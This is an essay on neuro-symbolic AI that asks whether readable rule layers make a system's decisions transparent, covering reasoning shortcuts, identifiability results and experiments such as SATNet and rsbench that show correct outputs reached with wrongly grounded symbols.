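Readable rules also allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system always meets some requirement. If each symbol is treated as either true or false, it is easy to prove that the driving rule outputs "stop" whenever the symbol pedestrian is true. But people on the street care that the car stops whenever there is a pedestrian. Concluding that requires a further assumption, which the proof does not establish, that the symbol is true whenever there is a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues warn that wrong grounding undermines verification tools for this reason, since designers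 state the requirement in terms of concepts the network has learned.

The guarantee requires less than correct grounding, because it fails only if the network misses a pedestrian. A false alarm makes the car stop unnecessarily, which does not break the guarantee but does make the explanation "the car stopped for a pedestrian" false. Meeting the guarantee and giving true explanations can therefore conflict. If engineers had the module report a pedestrian on even slight evidence, the car would be safer for pedestrians, but its explanations would be true less often.

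Combined with a measured error rate, the proof gives a weaker but usable guarantee. If the module misses one pedestrian in a hundred during testing, the car will fail to stop for at most one in a hundred on streets like those in the tests.

Marra and colleagues make the same qualification about shields, programs that check an agent's proposed actions against a formal specification and block or repair those that violate it. A shield that forbids "go" when the symbol "pedestrian" is true will not block that action if the symbol is wrongly false. They write that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. Where full certification is not feasible, they suggest bounds on the probability of failure or guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions.

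### A true account of the machine

One objection to Premise 2 is that a trace can be true even when there is no red light. "The red_light symbol had the value 0.9, and the rule turned this into 'stop'" accurately describes what happened in the computer. This description meets Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions and does not depend on grounding.

This is correct, and it helps to distinguish, as Sullivan does in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), between explaining how a model works and using the model to explain something in the world. A software engineer investigating unnecessary braking wants to know how the system works. The trace shows that the rules worked correctly and that the fault lies in perception, which saves the engineer a lot of searching.

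A passenger or a court usually asks about the street, so for them the name red_light is the informative part of the trace. The name has no role in the purely internal account, which would be just as true if it read "G1 had the value 0.9". From that account, the engineer can predict that setting G1 to false will change the output, but not which change in the street would let the car drive on. Premise 2 should therefore be that the derivation explains the decision in terms of the world only if the symbols are true of the input. This narrower premise survives, and it is still the one that matters because proponents usually promise users and regulators explanations of this kind.

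### Testing a module without opening it

The most developed reply to the argument concerns premise 4. On this reply, the perception module is opaque, but this doesn't matter much, because people can find out how reliable a process is without following its steps. For example, hardly anyone who uses a thermometer knows the physics of glass and mercury. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long debated whether users of scientific instruments need to know what happens between input and output.

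Sullivan argues that the limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about. She starts with a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two types of coin lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30 percent of its neighbours are of its own type. After enough moves the board is segregated. The model is simple enough to run by hand, but according to Sullivan it showed only how segregation could come about, and did not explain it in any actual city, until researchers had evidence that people move for such reasons.

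She then compares two opaque neural networks. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The other guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, and its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But it picked up grooming habits and the conventions of profile pictures, which are unrelated to those hormones. Since the networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that the difference in understanding must come from the evidence outside them.

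Her example of Schelling's model supports premise 2. The model resembles the rule layer of a hybrid system, since anyone can follow its rules, but they explain nothing about the world until someone has checked what the pieces stand for. Her cancer network example, however, suggests that people can do this checking while the network stays opaque. Critics have answered that this checking is enough only for a weak kind of understanding, and that explaining why something happens requires more insight into the network.

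Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, ask what justifies belief in the results of opaque computer simulations. They adapt reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Their evidence for reliability comes from verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. For red_light, validation would mean comparing the symbol with what people see in a sample of images. An engineer could test robustness by building several different networks and checking whether they agree. Durán and Jongsma extend the approach to medical AI but add that a reliable result does not by itself justify a doctor in acting on it.

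Reliability testing is a good answer to the complaint that symbols may be wrong. It replaces "this explanation holds if red_light is correct" with "red_light is correct in 97 percent of cases like this one", which is often what people need. But the test has to check the symbol itself, because the pipeline can make correct "stop" and "go" decisions with wrong symbols. The engineers therefore need some images in which people have marked the red lights, and many hybrid systems were designed to avoid such labelling. This adds work but doesn't rule out reliability testing, since a test sample can be much smaller than a training set.

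A high average success rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Durán discusses an objection that Humphreys raised later, using the example of forensic face recognition. If a system with an excellent record wrongly places an innocent person at a crime scene, that one error may be a reason to stop trusting it, even though its success rate has barely changed. Durán finds the objection compelling and sets out conditions under which people should suspend, revise or override their judgement that an algorithm is reliable. He also cites the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds after launch. It reused software that had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large a number for the software to store. A perception module that works well in one city could fail in another for a similar reason. Sullivan notes that the skin cancer network is unreliable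 on darker skin because its training images showed mostly white skin.

A further question is what makes the tests trustworthy. Durán and Formanek require reasons to think that each source of evidence is itself reliable, and they concede that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. In practice, people stop when the evidence is good enough for the purpose. In a later article, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that when errors carry greater risk, a model needs both stricter testing against the world and more transparency. By that reasoning, a test record that is good enough for sorting holiday photographs would not be good enough for driving a car.

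Relying on this reply weakens the case for hybrid systems. If testing is enough to justify trust in an opaque perception module, it could also justify trust in a network that maps pixels directly to "stop", and readable rules would then be unnecessary for trust. Proponents of hybrid systems can still argue that rules make testing more informative. When a hybrid system fails a test, engineers can see whether the symbol or the rule was at fault, and they can test red_light once and reuse the result under a new set of traffic rules.

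### Has the opacity moved or shrunk?

The word "moves" suggests that there is as much opacity as before, which nothing in the four premises supports. Under Humphreys's definition, a process is either opaque to someone or it isn't, so there are no amounts to compare. He mentions that one could define partial and full opacity but leaves this to the reader. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use the word "opacity" sometimes for a property of AI systems and sometimes for the situation of the people who deal with them. In the second sense, opacity is not a fixed quantity that could move from one component to another.

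Someone who wants to understand a decision has less left to find out with the hybrid system than with a network that goes straight from pixels to "stop". The end-to-end network does not show which features of the street mattered or how they combined. In the hybrid system, the rules determine how the features combine, and the trace lists the ones that counted. The remaining questions are whether there was a red light, which anyone with the image can answer, and how the network detected it. Creel likewise argues that one form of transparency can suffice for a particular goal even when full transparency is out of reach.

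For someone who can't see the image, a hybrid system can be worse than a neural network alone. A passenger who reads "red light, therefore stop" may believe a false explanation, whereas a passenger who gets only "stop" from a neural network knows that they have no explanation.

In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) makes a more positive case for readable intermediate states. Yang argues that AI systems should have checkpoints, which are states that people can read without extra tools and edit to change the output. In one example, an AI agent handles a customer's refund request, and the company can inspect or correct the refund amount because a mistake there would be costly. Yang accepts that the value at a checkpoint comes from an "opaque sub-computation", but people can catch a bad value before it has consequences.

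A rule layer makes this kind of intervention possible, because changing red_light changes the probability of "stop" by a known amount. It does not ensure that the checkpoint means what people take it to mean, which Yang's definition also requires. A checkpoint is therefore more useful when someone can find out the right value independently. A clerk can compare a refund with the order record, and an accident investigator can compare red_light with the camera footage, but a passenger in a moving car usually has no time to check.

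*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* also proposes formal logic as a common language between people and networks. Users would query a trained network in logical terms and then accept or reject changes to it. The paper acknowledges that a network can satisfy its logical specification with concepts that differ from what people expect, and relies on user involvement to reduce this risk. That is reasonable, but users can correct only the mismatches they notice, and a name such as red_light makes a mismatch harder to notice.

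The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that hybrid systems are as opaque as neural networks alone. The remaining opacity is in the perception step, and how much remains depends on what a person can check.

### People cannot explain their own perception

A driver who stops at a red light does not know how their visual system recognised it. People still accept "I stopped because the light was red" as an answer, so it may seem unfair to demand more from a machine. Reliabilists can explain why the driver's answer is acceptable. As Durán notes, their theory also covers perception, introspection and the testimony of others, and people can have justified beliefs in all these cases without following the process that produced them.

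The comparison largely answers the complaint about unexplained symbols. If people accept a driver's report without an account of the visual system, they have no general reason to reject a trace because the perception module is opaque. The comparison does not answer the complaint about wrong symbols. A driver who brakes for a shop sign and reports a red light has also given a false explanation, and others would reject it once they saw the sign.

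People also know far more about drivers' perception than about a new network's. Drivers have used the words "red light" with other people since childhood, and the ways they go wrong, such as being dazzled by the sun, are familiar. A network may go wrong in ways no person would, as the classifier that responded to snow did.

These are differences in evidence, and thorough tests of the symbol on varied streets could make up for many of them. If a network passed such tests, its traces would be about as credible as a driver's explanations. But a network that has learned only from correct decisions is more like a driver whose instructor only ever said "stop" and "go". That driver might use "red light" for pedestrians as well, and could give false explanations for years while still stopping whenever necessary.

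## How a system can be right with the wrong symbols

A network trained only on "stop" and "go" labels can use the symbol red_light for pedestrians without ever making a wrong decision. This is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of symbols that still yields correct outputs under the rules. Researchers had noticed such cases in hybrid systems since 2018, but analyzed them mathematically only later. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato and Teso (2023) linked shortcuts to the optima of the loss, the network settings that training cannot improve. This makes it possible to work out from the rules and the training data whether a network that gets every output right must also have the right symbols.

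### From the car to the ambulance

Suppose the perception module sets red_light to true whenever an image shows a red light or a pedestrian, and never sets pedestrian to true. The rule stops the car if either symbol is true, so the car stops whenever it should. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) considers reusing such a module in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency if nobody is on the road.

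| On the street | Symbol reported | Car | Ambulance | Correct for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | go | go | go |
| red light | red_light | stop | go | go |
| pedestrian | red_light | stop | go | stop |
| both | red_light | stop | go | stop |

The car makes the correct decision on all four streets, so a test that checked only its decisions would reveal no errors, however many images it used. Only its explanation is false: on the third street the trace reads "red light, therefore stop", although there is no red light. The ambulance makes the wrong decision on the last two streets and drives toward pedestrians. A reviewer who read its new rule would have no reason to object, because the rule itself is sensible.

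Another module might make the opposite mistake and report a pedestrian for every red light. The car would behave exactly as before, but the ambulance would wait at empty junctions, losing time but endangering nobody on the road. Someone who sees only the car's decisions cannot tell which of these modules it has.

Marconato and colleagues, in their 2026 overview, consider shortcuts a problem only in some uses. If people need only accurate decisions that obey the rules, a system with a shortcut can provide them. Shortcuts cause harm when people read the explanations or use the symbols for something new. Errors can also spread to new symbols. If engineers later add a symbol for stop signs, with a rule that the car must stop at them, the module may confuse stop signs with its already faulty red_light.

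A reasoning shortcut differs from the mistake made by the classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. That classifier would have mislabeled huskies in snow, so photographs of them would have exposed the mistake. The driving shortcut gives the right output for every combination of lights and pedestrians, so training on images of all of them would not eliminate it.

A network can reach this state through training steps like the one described earlier, which raise red_light most if it already has the higher value, whatever the image shows. After enough such steps, red_light is close to 1 on images of pedestrians. The probability of "stop" is then also close to 1 and the loss is close to zero, so further training changes the network very little.

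### Two sums and four digits

Whether a shortcut exists in the digit-adding program depends on which sums are in the training data. Suppose the program trains on scans of only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and one classifier reads each image separately. The classifier could learn to read all four digits correctly, but Marconato and colleagues point out that it could also read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. The first sum then becomes 3 + 6, which is still 9, and the second becomes 1 + 4, which is still 5.

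Many other readings also give the correct sums. Two digits can add up to 9 in ten ways, counting order, and to 5 in six ways, so 60 readings of the four digits (10 × 6) fit, and 59 of them are wrong. A million more scans of the same two sums would not change this, because each scan repeats one of the same two equations. The classifier would get better at coping with untidy handwriting, but could still label a 4 as a 3.

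Adding two sums to the data removes every shortcut. With 5 + 5 = 10, the classifier has to read 5 as 5, since it reads both images the same way. It then has to read 4 as 4 to get the old sum 4 + 5 = 9 right. With 3 + 5 = 8, it has to read 3 as 3, and therefore 2 as 2 to get the old sum 3 + 2 = 5 right.

Without those additions, the fault would show as soon as someone asked for a different sum. Given a 4 and a 2, the program would read 3 and 4 and answer 7 instead of 6. The car's shortcut is harder to discover because the driving rule doesn't expose it on any street.

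### Counting the shortcuts

To count shortcuts, it helps to ignore the images and look only at which true symbols become which learned symbols. Write g for the true assignment of symbols in an input and α(g) for the assignment that the perception module gives it. Write β(c) for the output that the rules derive from an assignment c. The number of shortcuts is then

(number of maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1.

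The condition means the rules give the same output for the learned symbols as for the true ones. The 1 stands for correct grounding, the map that leaves every assignment unchanged. Marconato and colleagues proved the formula in their 2023 paper. It counts only deterministic shortcuts, which always turn a given true assignment into the same learned one.

A small example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Two bits have four possible assignments (00, 01, 10 and 11), and a map sends each assignment to one of these four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. If the training data cover all four assignments, a map fits when it sends 00 and 11 to assignments with equal bits, and 01 and 10 to assignments with different bits. Each assignment then has two options, so 2⁴ = 16 maps fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

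Only one shortcut remains if the same classifier reads each bit separately. Such a classifier can read both values correctly, swap them, label every bit 0 or label every bit 1. The last two make the bits look equal every time, so they fail whenever the bits differ. A network that swaps the values could get every XOR right while misreading every bit, because swapping both bits doesn't change whether they differ.

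Marconato and colleagues show that the rules make a large difference. They compare two rules for computing an output from two bits, A and B.

| Rule | Output for 00 | Output for 01 | Output for 10 | Output for 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A + B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under 2A + B, every assignment has a different output, so only the correct map fits and there is no shortcut. Under "A or B", the assignment 00 must map to itself, but each of the other three can map to any of those three. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps that fit, of which 26 are shortcuts.

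The driving rule is also "A or B", with A for red_light and B for pedestrian, so the car has 26 possible shortcuts too. A map is safe for the ambulance if it keeps pedestrian true on both kinds of street that have a pedestrian. Each of those two kinds has two safe options out of three, and a street with only a red light can go to any of the three, so 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 of the 27 maps are safe, counting the correct one. The other 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian on at least one kind of street.

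The number of maps that give the correct output grows quickly with the number of symbols. If M assignments lead to the same output, each can be mapped to any of the M, which multiplies the total by M^M. For example, if the module also has to predict green_light, which the driving rule does not mention, two assignments lead to "go" and six to "stop", so 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624 maps give the correct output.

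Even finding out whether a task has a shortcut can be hard. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) proved in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that this question is coNP-complete, which means that no known method answers it quickly in every case. They studied tasks in which each kind of image corresponds to exactly one symbol value. If two values can be swapped and the rules still hold, such a task has a shortcut, but it can also have shortcuts that no swap of two values reveals. For example, suppose a system has to learn the days of the week only from which day follows which. Swapping two days, such as Monday and Thursday, would break the order, but moving every day forward by one would not.

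A count above zero means only that the outputs do not distinguish the correct map from the others that fit. The counts are not probabilities, because a network does not pick a map at random. It may well find the correct one even if thousands of others fit. Whether it does depends on factors other than the outputs, and only experiments can show how often it happens.

### When correct outputs guarantee correct symbols

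A real module can also mix several maps, for instance by reporting a red light for half of all pedestrians and a pedestrian for the rest. Ruling out deterministic shortcuts might therefore seem to leave plenty of others. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, proved that it does not, under certain assumptions. If a task has no deterministic shortcut, then any model that fits the outputs perfectly has the right symbols. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data can settle its value, so this is an identifiability theorem. For a system with fixed rules, it assumes the following:

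- The correct output depends on the input only through the true symbols, and it agrees with the rules.
- Each input has one definite set of true symbols, which a good enough network could work out.
- Each assignment of symbols leads to exactly one output.
- If two assignments lead to different outputs, splitting the probability between them makes the system less sure of its answer than it would be with the better of the two alone. Bortolotti and colleagues call this extremality.

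The first two can fail on real streets. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, the image does not determine the true symbols. If drivers in the training data also stopped for fallen trees, the output depends on something the system has no symbol for. Training on the label "stop" then pushes the module to turn on red_light or pedestrian for a tree, because the rule can't produce the right output any other way. A vocabulary that is too small can therefore lead to wrong symbols even if every label is correct.

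The extremality assumption ensures that splitting probability between symbols that give different answers makes the output less certain. Suppose DeepProbLog divides its probability equally between the digit pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2). It then gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each, whereas either pair alone would give its own sum a probability of 1. Training therefore favours a definite answer. A rule layer that used only the more probable pair would break the assumption. With such a layer, a module could put 40 percent of its probability on wrong digits and still fit every output perfectly.

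The theorem helps only if the count is zero. If the rules derive the same output from two different assignments, and the network is flexible enough to learn any map, perfect outputs do not guarantee correct symbols even with unlimited data. The formula's condition has to hold for every assignment that occurs in the training data, so adding more images of a pedestrian does not reduce the count if their assignment is already there. New data reduce the count only if they contain new combinations of symbols, and in the driving task 26 shortcuts remain even when the data contain every combination.

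Xiao-Wen Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by a different route, which Marconato and colleagues summarise. Yang's group measures how much the rules reveal about the symbols by the average number of symbol assignments that an output rules out. With two driving symbols there are four assignments. "Go" rules out three and "stop" rules out one, so if half the images carry each label, the average is 2. The maximum is 3, which 2A + B reaches because each of its outputs leaves only one assignment. Whenever the average is below the maximum, some perception module has zero output error but unlimited symbol error. Symbol error is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a module that gives the true symbols a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty.

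Many systems cannot properly represent uncertainty between two readings that fit equally well, because they treat their symbols as independent. For example, an XOR input of 1 followed by 0 gives the same output as the shortcut's reading, 0 followed by 1. To give both readings equal weight, a module would have to give each bit a probability of 0.5. If the bits are independent, 00 and 11 then get a probability of 0.25 each, which leaves only 0.5 for the correct output. The module does better on the training outputs by giving one reading all the weight, even if that reading is wrong. If a module has learned only from outputs, a value of 0.9 for red_light is therefore weak evidence of a red light.

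### Addition with a shared classifier

Some tasks can be solved only with the right symbols. Addition has no shortcut if the training data contain all pairs of digits from 0 to 9 and one classifier labels each image separately. When a pair shows the same digit d twice, the correct sum is 2d. The classifier gives both images the same label α(d), so 2α(d) = 2d and therefore α(d) = d.

*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) turned this idea into a general condition, which Marconato and colleagues call k-unambiguity. The rules are k-unambiguous if, when all k items in an input have the same symbol value, each value leads to a different output. Addition meets the condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different. XOR does not, because two 0s and two 1s both give 0, which lets the swap go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues proved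 that the condition is sufficient for learning the right symbols from outputs if one classifier of limited complexity reads all the items. It is also necessary if the method has to work for every possible distribution of data.

The result also covers networks that make some mistakes. A misread digit can go unnoticed if another mistake in the same pair cancels it out, as when a classifier reads a 4 as a 5 and a 5 as a 4. But if a pair shows the same digit twice and the classifier misreads both images in the same way, the sum is always wrong. If the classifier misreads a small fraction e of images, such pairs make up roughly e² of the data. An output error of 1 percent therefore guarantees only that the symbol error is at most about √0.01, or 10 percent, times a constant that depends on the task. For sums of four digits, the square root becomes a fourth root, and the figure rises to about 32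 percent. With two digits, halving the permitted symbol error takes roughly four times as many training pairs.

The third premise of the argument that opacity moves to the perception step is therefore false for addition, because the addition rule is part of a proof that the symbols are right. Someone who knows that the program was trained on all pairs, used one classifier and gets practically every sum right has good reason to believe its trace "4 + 5, therefore 9" without looking inside the network.

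But the rule alone cannot provide this evidence. If a single network read both images together and could learn any map, it could swap the two digits, or turn any pair into any other pair with the same sum. By the counting method above, more than 10⁷⁸ maps would then fit. The evidence also depends on knowing the sums. Marra and colleagues describe a variant in which the program gets three images and only the information that the first two digits add up to the third. A classifier that reads every image as 0 satisfies this constraint, because 0 + 0 = 0.

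The guarantee also applies only to images like those in training. A classifier trained only on plain 7s may misread a 7 with a bar through it, as any other network might.

### What determines the count

The formula shows which parts of a task determine the number of shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues identified four in 2023: the rules, the coverage of the training data, the training objective and the maps the network can learn. Comparing 2A + B with "A or B" isolates the effect of the rules because the tasks are otherwise identical.

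A map has fewer conditions to meet when the training data covers fewer situations. Suppose the driving system's training images contain no pedestrians. A map can then send a street with a pedestrian to any of the four assignments, with or without a red light, so 1 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 maps fit the training data and the number of shortcuts rises from 26 to 47. Some of the new shortcuts treat a street with a pedestrian as an empty road, so the car would fail to stop.

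The training objective can exclude maps that give correct outputs. Engineers sometimes add a second network, called a decoder, trained to redraw the input image from the symbols. With the two sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, one shortcut reads both 2 and 5 as 4. This shortcut would now have a high loss, because a 4 would not show the decoder which of the two digits to draw. If the decoder can identify the digit only from its symbol, the remaining shortcuts are the 35 out of 59 that give each of the four digits a different symbol. One of these reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6.

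The network's design determines which maps it can learn. Reading each bit separately reduced the number of shortcuts for XOR from 15 to 1, with no change to the rules or the data. This works well for digits because they arrive as separate images. A dashcam image shows the lights and the pedestrians together, so something has to find and separate them before a network can read them one at a time.

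None of the four depends on the method that connects the rules to the network. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning all give the same output when the symbols are certain, so they have the same deterministic shortcuts when the task and the learnable maps are the same. Switching from probabilities to fuzzy logic alone does not remove those shortcuts.

### When the system learns its rules too

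In the systems described so far, an engineer writes the rules, and only the symbols can be wrong. Other systems, including concept bottleneck models trained without symbol labels, learn both the symbols and the rules from examples. Bortolotti and colleagues showed that these systems can have joint reasoning shortcuts, in which the symbols, the rules or both are wrong but the outputs are still correct.

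Their example is a program that decides whether the sum of two digits is odd. When the rule is fixed, the module can take a shortcut by reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, since this does not change whether the sum is odd. If the program must also learn the rule, and the training data contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one, it can use the same two symbols and learn to subtract the second from the first. With 1 meaning odd, this gives the correct answer for every kind of pair in the training data: 0 − 0 = 0 for two even digits, 1 − 1 = 0 for two odd digits, and 1 − 0 = 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one.

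If someone then enters a 4 followed by a 7, the program computes 0 − 1 = −1, which is not a possible answer. With the fixed rule, the same wrong symbols would still have given the right output. The learned rule is readable and simpler than the true one, but it would mislead anyone who took it as an explanation of how to tell odd sums from even ones.

Learned symbols have no names at first, so Bortolotti and colleagues allow for renaming. If a module swaps 0 and 1 and the learned rules swap them back, the researchers count the result as correct, because people can find the right names afterwards by comparing the symbols with a few labelled examples. When the rules are fixed, the same swap is a shortcut, since the engineer has already decided what 0 and 1 mean. A joint shortcut is a combination of symbols and rules that fits the outputs perfectly but can't be turned into the true combination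 by renaming. The identifiability theorem extends to learned rules, so if there are no deterministic joint shortcuts, a perfect fit guarantees the right symbols and the right rules, up to renaming.

There can be far more joint shortcuts than ordinary ones. For a version of the odd-sum task with only a few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 63 ordinary shortcuts and about 111,000 joint ones. Most of these joint shortcuts differ only in what the rules would do with symbol values that the module never produces, and without such duplicates, about 127 remain. In the largest version they counted, the corresponding figures are about 262,000 ordinary shortcuts and 4.2 million joint ones.

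Correcting only the symbols or only the rules is not enough. If people gave the program the true rule, the module could still read all even digits as 0. If they labelled every symbol instead, the module would learn the right symbols, but the program could still learn wrong rules for symbols that nearly always occur together. Suppose a driving system has correct symbols for red lights and the brake lights of the car in front, and the two almost always appear together in its training images. It could learn to stop only for brake lights, and then drive through a red light when there is no car ahead.

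## Experiments on systems that learn symbols from outputs alone

Researchers measure how often training ends in a shortcut by training systems on data whose true symbols they know. They withhold those symbols during training, then use them to score the perception module. In one well-known early case, the symbols had leaked into training unnoticed.

### SATNet and visual Sudoku

In Sudoku, a player completes a 9-by-9 grid so that every row, column and 3-by-3 block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network layer that learns such rules from solved puzzles. The layer's weights represent logical clauses, and for each puzzle it searches for values of the empty cells that satisfy as many clauses as possible. After training on 9,000 puzzles supplied as symbols, it solved 98.3 percent of 1,000 new ones.

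Visual Sudoku is harder because the puzzle is given as scans of handwritten digits. A perception module reads each cell and passes the result to the SATNet layer. Wang and colleagues trained both parts together and reported that the system solved 63.2 percent of new puzzles, while conventional networks solved at most 0.1 percent. A module that reads single digits with 99.2 percent accuracy reads all 36 or so given digits correctly in only about 75 percent of puzzles, so they estimated that even a perfect solver would solve only about that many. The system appeared to have learned both what handwritten digits mean and how Sudoku works at the same time, from solutions alone.

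*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2020) identified the flaw in the published code. The loss compared all 81 cells of the system's answer with the completed grid, including those given in the puzzle. This is harmless when the puzzle is supplied as symbols, because the layer copies the given cells and can't get them wrong. When the puzzle is supplied as images, the copied values are the perception module's readings, so comparing them with the completed grid amounts to training the module on a label for every given digit. When Chang and colleagues left those cells out of the loss, accuracy fell to 0 percent even on the training puzzles, and the module never learned to read digits better than chance.

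They also repeated the original experiment, with the leak still present, from ten different sets of random starting weights. Eight runs solved no puzzles. In the other two, the share of solved puzzles stayed at zero until the module could read digits, then began to rise. The system had first learned the symbols from labels and had then learned the rules.

Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, traced the failed runs to details of the code. Their corrected version solved 66.5 percent of puzzles with the leak and still 0 percent without it. They then found a way to train the system without labels for the given digits. A separate network sorts the digit images into groups by appearance. This doesn't show which digit each group represents, and neither do the rules of Sudoku, because swapping all the 3s and 7s in a valid grid produces another valid grid.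 But the labels for the empty cells do. If eight images in a row belong to eight different groups and the label of the one empty cell is 7, the remaining group must be the 7s. Training first matches groups to digits while the SATNet layer learns the rules, then continues on the whole system. The resulting system solved 64.8 percent of puzzles and read 98.9 percent of the given digits correctly.

The repair worked only when the sorting step was at least about 88 percent accurate, and it fell short of that in 4 of 10 runs. The number of groups must also be set in advance, and things with the same name have to look alike. Handwritten digits suit the repair well, but street scenes would be harder because a red traffic light may look more like a brake light than one pedestrian looks like another.

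SATNet without the leak did not take a reasoning shortcut, because its outputs were wrong too, so nobody would have relied on its explanations. Wrong symbols are easy to detect in Sudoku because they usually lead to wrong outputs. When Topan and colleagues changed a single given digit in puzzles supplied as symbols, the share solved fell from 96.6 percent to 3.2 percent if the altered puzzle still had a solution, and to 0 if it had none. The driving rule, by contrast, gives the right output for many wrong symbols.

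### Wrong symbols from complete data

Marconato and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks take the shortcuts that their theory allows. One task was XOR with three bits, where the output is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. The perception module received the bits themselves, not pictures of them, so it only had to pass them on. The training data contained every combination of bits. The researchers trained models with DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks until they had 30 with each method that produced nearly perfect outputs. All of these models had the wrong symbols. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, with every pair of digits in the training data, the shares of models with wrong symbols were 97, 83 and 100 percent, respectively.

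These models processed all the bits or digits of an input together. When the researchers made the module process each one separately, the share fell to zero for all three methods on both tasks. The drop was therefore due entirely to the change in network design, as the theory predicts for addition with a shared classifier.

Separate processing helps less if each position has its own classifier. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks known to allow shortcuts. On XOR with four handwritten bits and a separate classifier for each position, DeepProbLog got 99 percent of the outputs right but only 51 percent of the bits. A system that reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 in any two of the four positions would score about the same, because the two reversals cancel out. DeepProbLog's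 traces would therefore show a correct conclusion nearly every time, but the bit values in them would be about as accurate as random guesses.

### Digit sums and coloured shapes

In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, the system learns to add from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd ones. The missing pairs leave room for shortcuts, as with the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, even when one classifier reads every digit.

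In the Kand-Logic task in rsbench, each input is several pictures of three coloured shapes, and the system has to decide whether the pictures share a pattern, such as containing exactly two colours. A shortcut can mix up colours with shapes because the same kinds of pattern exist for both.

The table lists F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. For a symbol such as red_light, F1 combines the share of reported red lights that are real with the share of real red lights that the module reports. It is high only if both shares are high. Each score in the table is an average over all outputs or all symbols.

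| Task | System | Output score | Symbol score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, 16 pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | Marconato and colleagues |
| Digit sums, 16 pairs | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | Marconato and colleagues |
| Digit sums, 16 pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | Marconato and colleagues |
| Coloured shapes | DeepProbLog | 87 | 25 | Bortolotti and colleagues |
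| Coloured shapes | Logic Tensor Networks | 77 | 35 | Bortolotti and colleagues |

On the digit sums, a module that guessed at random would have had a symbol score of about 10. Scores near zero mean that the modules had learned to give almost every digit a consistent but wrong name. A user of the Logic Tensor Network would have seen correct sums, but almost every explanation would have contained the wrong digits. The model trained with semantic loss has no rule trace, but anyone who took its symbols as reasons would have been misled just as often.

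Later tests have produced similar results. In the 2024 tests, DeepProbLog scored 94 for outputs and 6 for symbols on the same digit task, and used only about half of the ten digit names. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports that standard DeepProbLog, without the paper's remedy, scored 4 for symbols on the digit task and 25 on the coloured shapes.

The rule also affects how well models learn symbols. In another of the 2023 tests, the training data contained only three pairs of digits. Models trained with semantic loss to give the sums of these pairs scored 99.5 for outputs and 0 for symbols. Those trained to give the products scored 100 for outputs and 76 for symbols. But even these models always misread one of the digits, which the average symbol score does not show, and none of their explanations gave the right symbol for it.

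rsbench also includes a task with three-dimensional scenes, CLE4EVR, modelled on the well-known CLEVR images of simple objects such as cubes and spheres. The system has to decide whether at least two objects have the same colour and shape. If some combinations never appear in training, it can mistake blue cones for red pyramids and still be right that two objects match. Objects that hide one another make both perception and reasoning harder. Bortolotti and colleagues describe these shortcuts but left the task out of their main comparison of systems, so it adds an example and no measurement.

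### Driving scenes

The full BDD-OIA dataset has about 16,000 dashcam images for training, 21 symbols and four actions: go forward, stop, turn left and turn right. DeepProbLog, trained only on the actions, scored 71.4 for outputs and 39.4 for symbols in the 2023 tests. Marconato and colleagues found that, for some actions, the module output the same combination of symbols whatever the true combination was. Explanations of each of these actions would then have been the same on every street, and a user who read only a few might not have noticed.

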